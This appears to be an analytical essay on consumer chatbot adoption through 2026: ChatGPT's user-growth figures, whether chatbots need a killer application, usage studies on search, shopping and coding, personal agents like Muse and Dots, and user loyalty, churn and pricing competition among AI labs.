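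Even so, it is hard to say at what level the United States was saturated, because the measured share of users changes by almost 20 points with the wording of the question. When Epoch AI asked about the past week, 59.8% of men and 54.4% of women had used at least one AI tool, while 38.9% of people described themselves as weekly users. Among people aged 65 and over, the share using AI was about 34%, close to the share of that age group who were online in 2007. Older Americans' use of the internet kept rising for many years after that.

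### Two tests of fading novelty

One of Kantrowitz's examples of growth through novelty was the craze for Studio Ghibli cartoons in spring 2025. If novelty alone drew people in, the number of users should have dropped once they tired of the pictures.

ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 to an official 700 million in August. A few weeks into that period, in an interview at the TED conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure that Big Technology reported as approximately 800 million. If that figure was accurate, ChatGPT lost 100 million weekly users between spring and summer, as a fad might. It seems more likely that Altman was speaking loosely, because OpenAI did not announce 800 million until October.

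People kept using ChatGPT's image generator after the cartoons went out of fashion, and it became an ordinary part of the service. In November 2026 they were making 1.5 billion pictures a week, according to ClawBeat's summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. That is more than one a week for the average user.

The opposite happened with Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos. OpenAI released it in the United States and Canada at the end of September 2025. Although it was invitation-only, people downloaded it a million times in less than five days. Olivia Moore, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, later published an estimate that only about 1% of new users were still active after 30 days. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

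At that rate of retention, 10,000 of every million new users remain a month later, so the app stays busy only while new people keep arriving. The closure by itself is weaker evidence of fading interest than the retention estimate, because generating video takes a great deal of computing and OpenAI had other uses for its chips. But Sora offered little else to people who tired of making videos, whereas those who came to ChatGPT's image generator for a cartoon could also use the app for help with homework or a letter to the landlord.

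A spike in downloads shows very little about later growth. It is more useful to compare the retention of people who joined during the spike with that of people who joined in a quiet month. OpenAI could make this comparison for the spring of 2025 from records it already has.

### Whether growth stopped again in autumn 2026

OpenAI gave the figure of 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September, and Fry repeated it on 2 November in the interview with Kantrowitz. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Fry as saying that ChatGPT had gone "from one billion to 1.2 in just the last two months". Fry described this as roughly 100 million users in 30 days and another 100 million in another 30.

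Read literally, the statement means that ChatGPT had 1 billion users in early September, 1.1 billion in early October and 1.2 billion in early November. That implies about 1.09 billion on 29 September, when OpenAI was already claiming 1.2 billion. OpenAI called its 29 September figure "collective", so it may include people who use Codex or another product but not ChatGPT. There would have to be more than 100 million of them to explain the difference, which is hard to believe.

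A simpler explanation is that Fry was describing the two months from the end of July to the end of September, but did so a month late. This is consistent with an earlier post by OpenAI's finance chief, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), which gave "more than one billion weekly active users" on 8 September. That phrase could describe a number already well above one billion and rising towards 1.2 billion.

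If so, ChatGPT's growth slowed abruptly after September. At 100 million new users a month, it would have had about 1.3 billion users when Fry spoke and 1.4 billion by 2 December, when OpenAI held a press briefing. OpenAI would very likely have published either number. At the briefing it gave a figure of about 1.2 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, or more than 1.2 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

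Because OpenAI rounds its figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether growth stopped or only slowed. If it rounds to the nearest 100 million, the true number could have risen from 1.15 to 1.25 billion between the two dates. If it rounds down, the number could have risen from 1.2 to just under 1.3 billion. In either case, the number grew by at most about 50 million a month, half the summer's pace, and may not have grown at all.

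Revenue offers little help in telling a plateau from a pause. OpenAI's annualized revenue stalled in the autumn at about 20% below what the company had expected, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Journal attributed this at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester advised against choosing it over an Anthropic model for coding, which is a programmer's complaint rather than one from the general public.

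Nine weeks is too short to establish a plateau. The pause that began in autumn 2025, if growth of 20 million a month counts as a pause, lasted about nine months and was followed by the fastest growth reported for ChatGPT up to then.

### What would establish a real plateau

Telling a plateau from a pause takes at least a full year of level use, because a year includes every season once. If OpenAI still reports 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2027, counted in the same way, neither the school calendar nor a single bad model will be a good explanation. OpenAI would have to give the number to the nearest ten million, because if it reports in steps of 100 million, a service of this size can grow by 8% in a year without changing the reported number.

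Figures by country would show whether growth stopped because of saturation. Saturation would be a convincing explanation if use levelled off at a similar share of internet users in one country after another, starting with the richest. If use in India stopped growing at a small fraction of the American share, the product's price or usefulness would be a more likely cause, and the company could address either.

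Analysts would also need to know how many people join and leave, because the total can stay level with either low or high turnover. Suppose ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and 1% of them leave each month. It needs 12 million new or returning users a month to stay level, which it could keep up for decades. If 10% leave, it needs 120 million a month. Roughly 6 billion people are online, so in less than four years it would run out of people who had never tried it and could then only win back former users. Only the first case is a true plateau, because in the second new arrivals are temporarily masking a decline.

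To rule out a loss of users to rivals, someone has to count the users of all chatbots together, including people who reach one through a search engine, a messaging app or a phone's operating system, and count each person only once. Analytics firms that track apps and websites separately can't do this well, but a pollster can, by asking Americans and Indians the same question every November about which AI tools they had used in the past week and on how many days. The survey would cost very little compared with a data centre, and it would be more useful for this purpose than another rounded user total from OpenAI.

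## Whether chatbots need a killer application

Sceptics assume that no use makes a chatbot a daily need. A use that did would be a killer application, meaning a single use valuable enough that people adopt a technology for it.

The standard example of a killer application is VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote in 1979. When a user changed one figure in a budget, VisiCalc recalculated every total in seconds, which people working on paper had to do by hand. It cost about $100 and for its first year ran only on the Apple II, which cost well over $2,000 with the equipment most buyers needed. Accountants and managers went to computer shops to ask for VisiCalc and bought an Apple II to run it. They used it on most working days, had no good substitute and were willing to pay for it.

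A technology can also succeed as a general-purpose tool with many modest uses, none of which would justify adopting it on its own. Suppose each of a person's uses for a chatbot comes up about once a fortnight, independently of the others. With two such uses, the person has a reason to open the chatbot on 14% of days, or about once a week. With ten, the share of days rises to 1 − (13/14)^10, or 52%. With thirty, it reaches 89%, which can produce a near-daily habit without a killer application.

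Unlike an Apple II, ChatGPT is free to try. It attracted 1.2 billion weekly users without general agreement on its main use, but it may still need a killer application to get people to use it often and pay for it.

### Evans's argument and OpenAI's explanation

Evans estimated in May 2025 that 5% to 15% of people found a use for a chatbot every day, and that at least twice as many used one only once a week. These weekly users have already tried the product and can return to it for free, so neither ignorance nor price explains why they stay away on most days. Evans argues that on an average day they can't think of anything to do with it. A better model would improve the answers they get, but it wouldn't help them think of things to ask.

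Evans compares chatbots to web browsers, whose makers could improve the underlying software but found little to add to the interface beyond a box for typing and a space for results. He accepts that better models might lead people to use chatbots more, but thinks it at least as likely that people don't know what to do with a blank screen, or that a chatbot is the wrong product for what they need.

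According to Evans, OpenAI admits that people use its models for much less than the models can do. It calls this a "capability gap", which implies that users have yet to catch up. Evans suspects that OpenAI uses the phrase to avoid saying that the product doesn't clearly meet a need. He also thinks OpenAI is selling advertising partly so it can afford to give free users its most powerful models, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more.

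If OpenAI is right, people should find more uses for a chatbot the longer they have it. The company's June 2026 figures fit this, since users had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months, but trying a task doesn't mean they kept doing it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says that people were using ChatGPT for increasingly recurring tasks, but doesn't say how often anyone repeated one. It also reports that creating written and visual material was still the most common use among work messages on consumer plans, but had declined as more specialised tasks became popular. People may have been learning what else ChatGPT could do. But OpenAI thinks Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT, which would change the mix of tasks even if people hadn't discovered new uses.

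Other evidence fits both explanations. Epoch AI noted in December 2025 that only a small fraction of users regularly used the "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. This could be because people haven't discovered it, as OpenAI might argue, or because they don't need it, as Evans might.

OpenAI's explanation also makes its spending harder to justify. If consumers aren't using what today's models can do, they don't need a more capable model, and improving the product's design would cost much less than training one. Epoch AI raises a related doubt, because labs compete on tests of coding, science and mathematics, while most people use chatbots to look things up. Training for those tests may still help ordinary users, because models that do well on them have also tended to be good at finding information.

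### The example of 3G

Evans himself gives a good reason to doubt that a killer application is necessary. When he was a junior telecoms analyst in 2000, people kept asking him what the killer application would be for 3G, the mobile networks that would bring faster internet access to phones. He writes that this was the wrong question, because people wanted the internet in their pocket. They got it in a convenient form only when phones changed. Maps, messages, train times and photographs together then led people to use their phones constantly, though few would have bought a phone just for train times.

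The example is less encouraging for whoever funds the technology. In 2000, mobile operators paid £22.5 billion for 3G licences in Britain and about €50 billion in Germany. Apple didn't sell a 3G iPhone until 2008, and much of the profit from mobile internet went to Apple, Google and Facebook. A frontier lab could likewise be right about how much people will eventually use AI, but run out of money before they do. Evans also thinks most people may use AI as a feature of other products. A lab could then earn money by supplying the model, but its customers would be businesses.

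### What people use chatbots for

In Epoch AI's 2025 poll, 58% of Americans who had used AI in the past week said they had used it to look up information, 32% for help with writing, 30% for advice, 18% for technical tasks, 17% for multimedia and 16% for self-expression. These shares add up to 171%, so the average user used AI for only 1.7 of these six purposes that week. That supports Evans's view that most people have few reasons to open a chatbot, though someone can use one many times for the same purpose.

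The results differ when conversations are counted instead of people. In July 2025, 24% of ChatGPT conversations were for seeking information, up from 14% a year earlier, according to the Nigerian site Tech Digest, reporting on the working paper by Chatterji and colleagues. Information, practical guidance and writing together made up 77% of conversations. Epoch AI suggests that guidance takes up more messages because people ask more follow-up questions. If someone checks a fact in one message and then plans a week's meals in ten, a poll counts each use once, but meal planning accounts for ten of the eleven messages.

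In its Signals data for September 2026, OpenAI also sorts messages from individual accounts by purpose. "Asking" means seeking information or clarification, "doing" means wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means sharing a view or feeling without wanting anything in return. Writing and technical help are more common in messages about work than in other messages. The topic figures in Signals are shares of messages, so they can't show whether any one use brings the same person back every day.

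### A study of browsing at home

Frequency of use may be a poor test for a tool that saves people time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) examined what households did with the rest of their time online, using browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The records came from Comscore, which offers people free software and other incentives in return for tracking their home computers.

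By the last quarter of 2024, 16.3% of households had opened ChatGPT at least once on a home computer, up from 9.3% a year earlier. ChatGPT took up 0.40% of all households' browsing time. If the households that had tried it browsed about as much as the others, it took up roughly 2.5% of their browsing time.

Comparing adopters with everyone else would be misleading, because someone may take up ChatGPT after starting a course or losing a job, which changes their browsing anyway. The researchers therefore predicted adoption from what each household did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A language model listed five main activities for each website and judged how many of them ChatGPT could do or assist with. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time that it spent on sites where the answer was at least four:

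exposure = Σ (share of time on site j) × (1 if ChatGPT can help with 4 or 5 of the site's activities, otherwise 0)

Time on Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet raises a household's exposure, while time on Facebook or Netflix lowers it. Households with exposure one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. The researchers compared how browsing changed in more and less exposed households with similar demographics in the same region, and attributed the difference to ChatGPT.

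By this method, adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 (150 log points) and raised leisure's share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points. Time on productive tasks such as study, job hunting and shopping, including time in ChatGPT itself, did not change. Yet people mostly used ChatGPT around visits to productive sites. Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT made productive tasks about twice as efficient (a gain of 76% to 176%) and that people spent the time they saved on leisure.

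The efficiency figure comes from a model of how households divide their time, since browsing records don't show what people got done. If productive time stayed the same, the extra leisure must have replaced something else, such as time people used to spend away from the computer.

The leisure estimate is fragile too. Because one standard deviation of exposure changed adoption by only 2.5 percentage points, the method in effect multiplies any difference between more and less exposed households by 40. A difference of under 4% in leisure browsing could therefore produce the entire effect. Many highly exposed sites were for schoolwork, and 2021 was a pandemic year. A family whose children studied at home that year and later returned to the classroom might have started using its computer for games instead of lessons without ever opening ChatGPT. The researchers control for the broad mix of sites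 each household visited, which reduces this risk but may not remove it. They also had no data from phones.

Even if the true effect is much smaller, the study describes how a chatbot can be useful without holding much attention. It saves someone half an hour, which they then spend on Facebook or Netflix. Those companies can earn money from the extra time, while the lab has to charge users for the time it saved them.

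### Search

Most people look something up every day, which makes search an obvious candidate for a killer application. In November 2026, Adam Fry of OpenAI said that ChatGPT's volume of search-like queries had reached about 20% of Google's. OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, so one conversation can contain several searches (Southern, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, 2026). It does not count questions that ChatGPT answers without going online, such as the meaning of a term (InternetUA, *OpenAI заявила про стрімке зростання пошуку через ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI did not give the source of its Google figure or say which period and countries it covered (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*).

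The 20% figure is surprisingly high. If Google still handles the 14 billion searches a day it reported in 2025, a fifth of that is 2.8 billion. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users still averaged 26 messages a week, as users did in July 2025, they would send about 4.5 billion a day, and more than 60% of those would have to trigger a web search to reach 2.8 billion. People may be sending many more messages now, or ChatGPT may be going online for requests that nobody would have typed into Google. ChatGPT usually determines automatically whether to search, so OpenAI could raise the count by making it search more readily.

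Outside estimates are lower and older. Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing, estimated from mid-2025 data that ChatGPT had about 12% of Google's search volume. Rand Fishkin, who runs the audience-research company SparkToro, found 66 million search-like ChatGPT prompts a day, or one for every 210 Google searches, according to Search Engine Land's *Google is still 210x bigger than ChatGPT in search*. These estimates differ by a factor of 25, presumably largely because they define a search differently. Even 12% would be impressive, since Microsoft's Bing had about 3% of the search market in 2023 after many years of development, according to InternetUA.

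People search often, but a chatbot they use for search is easy to replace. Google has added an AI mode to its search engine, and people already know where to find it. People also aren't used to paying for search, because advertisers have always paid for it.

### Health, schoolwork and shopping

Fry said that early users mostly wanted help with writing and coding, and that over the past year they had moved into subjects that need current information, including health and finance. Help with a frightening symptom may matter more to someone than a hundred ordinary searches, but most people don't need it every week. Blank and colleagues found education among the main activities surrounding ChatGPT use at home. Schoolwork is frequent during term, but students stop for the holidays and often have little money. Any leading chatbot will explain a blood test or a quadratic equation. Health advice also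 carries legal risk for a lab. The parents of an engineer with epilepsy have sued OpenAI, alleging that their child died after following medication advice from ChatGPT.

One subscription covers everything ChatGPT does, so it is hard to tell how much people pay for either use. That arrangement suits a tool with many modest uses. If ten uses are each worth $2 a month to someone, a $20 subscription is worth buying even though no single use would justify it. But free versions and free rivals already provide much of this value.

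Shopping rose from 7.8% of ChatGPT prompts in January 2025 to 9.8% in June, according to the consultancy Bain, which used a sample from Sensor Tower. The total number of prompts in the sample grew by nearly 70% over the same months, so the number of shopping prompts roughly doubled.

Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, studied this use in much more detail at Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. Ctrip's app includes Wendao, an assistant that answers questions about trips and leads users to hotels and tickets. Of 31 million people who logged in during two weeks of July 2025, 6.1% had ever started a chat with it. Only a tenth of them sent a request that the researchers could observe between 10 June and 15 August. This must be partly because most people book travel only now and then, but they clearly did not use Wendao often, even in summer.

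Wendao was most popular among people who tend to adopt new technology late. Among users aged 50 and over, 10.7% had tried it, compared with 4.6% of those under 24. Older people may find it easier to describe a trip than to choose keywords and filters. However, the app's heaviest users were also much more likely to have tried Wendao, and they saw its icon more often.

The researchers grouped each person's visits into "journeys", which may or may not end in a booking. In 53% of journeys with both a chat and a hotel search, people went back and forth between the two. The most common subject of chats, at 42%, was attractions, which are harder to find by keyword than a hotel in a given city. Yan and colleagues conclude that the assistant complements search more than it replaces it. People made no hotel search in 42% of journeys with a chat, but chat had not necessarily replaced search in those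 journeys, because someone asking which temples to visit may not need a hotel.

Journeys that alternated between chat and search led to a booking 43% of the time, against 18% for those with chat alone. This suggests that shopping conversations can happen close to a purchase, when advertisers and shops are most willing to pay. It doesn't show that chatting leads people to book, since those who are serious about a trip tend to chat and search more anyway. A general chatbot would have to compete for these conversations with assistants like Wendao, which can draw on the platform's own product data and reviews.

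### Coding

Coding comes closest to VisiCalc. A programmer can use an AI tool all day, few would want to go back to typing everything by hand, and programmers or their employers pay enough to make coding an important source of the labs' revenue. It may be easy to switch from one company's tool to another's, but that was soon true of spreadsheets as well.

Most consumers don't write programs, and only 18% of the AI users in Epoch AI's poll had used AI for technical tasks in the past week. VisiCalc was also mainly a tool for work. It made the personal computer a sensible business purchase when few households had a use for a spreadsheet. Coding could likewise make frontier models a sensible business purchase without making chatbots any more necessary to consumers.

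### Personal agents

An agent can suggest tasks as well as carry them out, so a user facing a blank screen doesn't have to think of one. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse, launched on 8 September, as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas. *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Muse is free, helps with purchases, and is available as an app and as a chatbot inside Meta's services. On 29 September, OpenAI launched Dots, agents within ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects.

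More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Setting up a free account, like downloading Sora, takes little more than curiosity. Internal figures reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* give a better idea of continued use. More than 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. The difference may be people who looked at what Muse had done or suggested without prompting it.

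More than 30% of account holders were active when the 3 million weekly users were counted, because that was earlier in the autumn, when there were fewer than 10 million accounts. But many of those users were new, and these figures don't show how many will still use Muse once the novelty wears off.

Dots had a narrower start. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that users needed a $100-a-month Pro plan until 2 December, and that OpenAI has now added the $20 Plus plan. OpenAI describes its Pro users as eager early adopters, so their enthusiasm is a weak guide to how often other people will want an agent. LifeVal, the company's test of everyday tasks, includes booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. A household may order groceries every week, but it books classes much less often and needs to leave each mailing list only once. An agent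 that handles such errands is another tool with many modest uses, though it may save more time on each.

Evans doubts that agents can easily connect to everything their users need. An agent handling a complicated purchase soon runs into an exception that requires the shop's own website and a human decision. Shops also have reasons not to cooperate. Evans points out that the grocery delivery service Instacart makes all of its profit from advertisements, which customers who send an agent won't see.

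*Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's other apps. He made that forecast six weeks after Muse launched as a free product. Dots, by contrast, are part of a paid plan, but they use a lot of computing. Fry said in November that bringing them to a mass audience would take a breakthrough in efficiency, and OpenAI now says it has made one. It says GPT-6.2 Sol, one of its newer models, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks.

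The cheapest plan that includes Dots now costs a fifth of what it did. If the cost of running each task has fallen to a seventh, and a Plus subscriber gives Dots as much work as a Pro subscriber used to, the cost of that work as a share of the monthly fee will fall by about 30%. But if the subscriber assigns 40% more tasks, as people might once they depend on an agent, the share will be the same as before.

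## Whether users stay with one company's chatbot

People can use chatbots more overall while becoming less loyal to any one of them. If someone uses ChatGPT in the morning and Gemini in the evening, neither OpenAI nor Google can count on that person's money. A lab recovers its costs only from the users it keeps, and only if rivals don't undercut its prices.

### What ties people to a service

A switching cost is what a user loses in time, money or convenience by moving to a rival. It limits how much more than the rival a company can charge. If two chatbots are equally good, a subscriber who looks T months ahead has no reason to move as long as

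p − r ≤ S / T

where p is the monthly price of the present chatbot, r is the rival's price and S is the one-off cost of switching. Suppose moving would take three hours, which the subscriber values at $20 an hour. S is then $60, and over a year it lets the company charge $5 a month more than its rival. The rival could wipe out that advantage by giving new customers three free months of a $20 plan.

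A service has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each user as others join. A messaging app, for example, is useless to someone who has nobody to message on it. Three free months of a rival app won't persuade people to leave the one their friends use, because their friends would have to switch too.

Switching costs matter less when people use several services at once, which economists call multi-homing. Someone who uses ChatGPT can also ask Gemini questions, and so can move to Gemini gradually without ever deciding to switch.

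### Evans's argument and the browser comparison

Evans argues that chatbots have no network effect. If ChatGPT remembers that a user's daughter is allergic to nuts, it can suggest better recipes, and a user who switched to a rival would have to mention the allergy again. But the recipes would be just as good if ChatGPT had a tenth as many users. Evans calls memory "stickiness, not a network effect" and thinks most people use chatbots too little to benefit from it.

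Evans allows that this could change. A model that learned continuously from its users might improve faster if it had more of them. OpenAI also hopes that people will use their ChatGPT accounts to link shops, calendars and other services. That would create a network effect if more users attracted more services and more services attracted more users. Evans doubts that this would lock anyone in, because a shop can connect to both ChatGPT and Gemini with much less work than it takes to write separate apps for the iPhone and Android.

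When products look alike and being ahead doesn't help a company stay ahead, Evans expects companies to compete on brand and distribution, meaning their ability to put a product in front of people. The usual precedent is Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web after its release in December 1994. Microsoft included its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows at no extra charge. Netscape had to make its browser free in 1998 and soon lost the lead. Google and Meta are now in Microsoft's position, since Google puts Gemini on Android phones and Meta puts its assistant inside WhatsApp.

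Evans adds that Microsoft's victory turned out not to matter much, because other companies created the valuable things on the web. Microsoft also lost its lead in about 2012, when Google's Chrome overtook Internet Explorer, even though Windows users had to download Chrome.

### How many users the rivals have

Google said on 11 August 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, but gave no exact figure (EconoTimes, *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users*, 2026). Anyone who opens the app once in a month counts as a user, according to 林's *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026). The total excludes AI Mode in Google's search engine, which has over 1 billion monthly users, and the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs. ChatGPT's figure of 1.2 billion is a stricter count because it includes only people who send a message in a given week.

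Outside estimates put the rivals further behind. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's monthly figures for May, which combine apps and websites. The web shares in the table come from Similarweb and exclude apps.

| Chatbot | Company's own count | Outside estimate of monthly users, May 2026 | Share of visits to AI websites, October 2026 |
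|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | 1.1 billion | 55.7% |
| Gemini | Over 1 billion a month | 662 million | 24.2% |
| Claude | – | 245 million | 11.5% |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | Under about 120 million | – |
| Grok | – | Under about 120 million | About 3% (spring) |

The last two estimates are derived from a report in The American Bazaar that Meta AI and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, each had less than 5% of a market that works out at about 2.4 billion users. Meta's own count of Meta AI users is at least eight times the estimate here, presumably because most people use the assistant inside WhatsApp, Messenger or Instagram. Salience reports that monthly users of the separate Meta AI app in the United States rose 435% between June 2025 and May 2026, though from a small base.

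Google's own count of Gemini users also appears to be about 30% above the estimate for May. Google reported 750 million users in February and 950 million in July, which would put May at around 870 million. Trackers may miss people who reach Gemini through Android without opening the app.

Grok's market share depends heavily on how it is measured. It had 15.2% of the app market in January, according to Nolan's *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026), but only about 3% of web visits, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. Its growth has since stalled, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

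### Losing share without losing users

ChatGPT's share of assistant users fell to 46.4% in May, while Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. These shares seem to count someone who uses two assistants twice. If so, ChatGPT's share can fall even if it loses no users. For example, if 100 people used only ChatGPT and 50 of them started using Gemini as well, ChatGPT would still have 100 users, but its share would fall from 100% to 67%.

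A survey that asks people to name one favourite avoids this problem. YouGov asked Americans who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tool they preferred. In July, 33.7% chose ChatGPT and 18.2% chose Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*. ChatGPT had lost 5.9 points since February and Gemini had gained 6.8, which cut ChatGPT's lead from 28 points to 16. So some of the shift to Gemini was a change in preference.

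### Why ChatGPT still leads

Distribution has helped Google and Meta less than the comparison with browsers would suggest. In *The State of Consumer AI* (2026), one analyst admits wrongly expecting them to win through distribution. ChatGPT is now four years old, about the age at which Netscape lost its lead, and its website still gets more than twice as many visits as Gemini's.

Gemini's share of web visits more than tripled in the year to spring 2026, according to The Decoder, and stood at about 27.8% around May, but it had slipped to 24.2% by October. 林 reports that ChatGPT's share had been edging up since April. Claude's share rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* explains Gemini's rise reasonably well, but it can't explain Claude's, because Anthropic has no phone system, search engine or social network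 through which to promote Claude. Web figures understate Google's advantage on Android, so Gemini may have kept growing there.

Habit is one likely reason for ChatGPT's lead. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's. Nearly all of ChatGPT's users could therefore use Google's AI on a site they already visit, but they still open ChatGPT. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* finds that ChatGPT's app has the highest ratio of daily to monthly users, with Claude slightly ahead of Gemini.

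ChatGPT's users also spend more time on it. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that users average about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. In May, ChatGPT had 55% of the three services' combined users and, if those averages hold for each service's whole audience, 71% of the time spent on them.

ChatGPT loses a smaller share of its users than Claude or Grok. Its churn rate, the share of users who stop using an app over a given period, was 25% in the spring, compared with 36% for Claude and Grok, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. The period appears to be 30 days. ChatGPT could not replace a quarter of its users every month for long, so either many of those who leave come back or the rate mainly describes new users. Claude's churn has fallen since 2025, when its 30-day rate was as high as 55%, according to Apptopia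 (2026).

Stored history is another reason to stay, though probably a weak one for now, because a user can ask ChatGPT to summarise what it has saved about them and paste the answer into a rival chatbot. Connected accounts could matter more. Someone who has given an agent such as Dots access to their email, calendar and favourite shops would have to connect each of them again elsewhere and trust a second company with them.

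The boycott of ChatGPT in March 2026, after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, showed that users can leave a chatbot quickly. Huang writes that many people who removed the app appeared to switch to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT led every day after that through the publication of Huang's report in June, but by a much smaller margin than before the boycott. Because switching is easy, people who left in protest can also easily return.

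### People who use more than one chatbot

Estimates of the share of users who use more than one company's chatbot range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths, depending on whom researchers study and over what period. Apptopia's estimate is at the low end, with one in five AI users having more than one app. Aigazine reports that 68% of visitors to ChatGPT's website don't visit a rival's, so 32% do. It also reports that visitors to Claude's and Grok's websites are much more likely to visit a rival's.

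Paying customers seem less likely to stick to one company's chatbot. YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival* (2026) examined emailed receipts from 17,130 Americans who had a paid Google AI plan in the first half of 2026. Among them, 24.5% also paid for Claude, 19.3% for ChatGPT and 6.7% for Perplexity, an AI search service. These figures count anyone with at least one receipt from a rival in those six months, so they include people who switched, such as someone who cancelled ChatGPT in February and moved to Google in March. Google's plans also include online storage, which some subscribers may want more than the chatbot.

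*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found the highest figure. In its late 2025 survey, 82.4% of respondents had used at least two chatbots in the past six months, and the average was 2.83. The survey recruited mainly through Reddit forums about technology, and four-fifths of respondents used AI daily, so the results describe enthusiasts. The 82.4% may also include people who tried a second chatbot for only a week.

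People may use several chatbots because each is best at something, or because they are interchangeable. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* concludes that consumers switch by task, but its figures suggest the chatbots are interchangeable. It found that 60% of AI users turned to ChatGPT for shopping and 57% to Gemini, while for entertainment and hobbies the figures were 65% and 59%. If people were choosing the best chatbot for each task, the percentages for the two should differ more.

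Awan and colleagues found that people who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had come to it from another chatbot rated it 2.82. They attribute the difference to habit and first impressions. Selection may explain much of it, because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it would often have stopped using it and so would not have rated it.

They also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. In response, 43.5% said they would keep their plan, 21.7% would choose a cheaper one, 20.3% would switch to a rival, and 14.5% would give up AI tools. On a $20 plan, 100 subscribers bring in $2,000 a month. If 43.5% of them paid $25 and the rest paid nothing, revenue would fall to about $1,090. OpenAI would need to keep 80 of the 100 at the higher price to still bring in $2,000.

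Real subscribers would probably be less likely to leave than these answers suggest. It is hard to believe that one in seven would give up AI altogether over $5 a month when free chatbots are available. People can say in a survey that they would leave without having to do it, and 69 enthusiasts are too few to base a price on. Still, the answers give OpenAI little reason to think it could raise prices on its own.

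### Developers choosing models

The most detailed retention data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through one account. Its records mostly show developers choosing models for their programs, whereas consumers choose an app and may not know which model it uses.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found in these records that most groups of new users soon left the model they had started with. The exceptions were people who adopted a model just as it first made some task possible. About 40% of those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it in the fifth month. Later adopters left much faster. The paper suggests that a developer who has built a working product around one model has little reason to rebuild it for another.

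Tunguz (2026), an investor, compares these rates with roughly 80% for Facebook and Instagram. The rates understate how well the labs keep customers, because they count a developer who moves from one Claude model to the next as lost even though Anthropic keeps the customer. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that using several models at once is also common among apps on OpenRouter.

Aubakirova and colleagues report that models priced 10% lower get only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and infer that demand responds weakly to price. But they are comparing different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so their figures can't show how many customers a lab would lose by charging more than a rival for the same quality.

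### If use doubled and prices fell to cost

Suppose 100 million people each pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and answering each person's requests costs the labs $8 a month. The labs have $1.2 billion a month left for training and everything else. If the number of subscribers then doubles, but the chatbots become interchangeable and competition pushes the price down to $8, monthly revenue falls from $2 billion to $1.6 billion. Inference also costs $1.6 billion, so subscriptions no longer pay for any training.

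Prices might not stay that low, because labs with no other income would have to stop training new models and the remaining labs could then charge more. Evans compares this to airliners and advanced chips, where rising costs left only a few manufacturers, though he doesn't know whether such an industry would have high or low margins. But a company with profits from another business could keep prices down for years.

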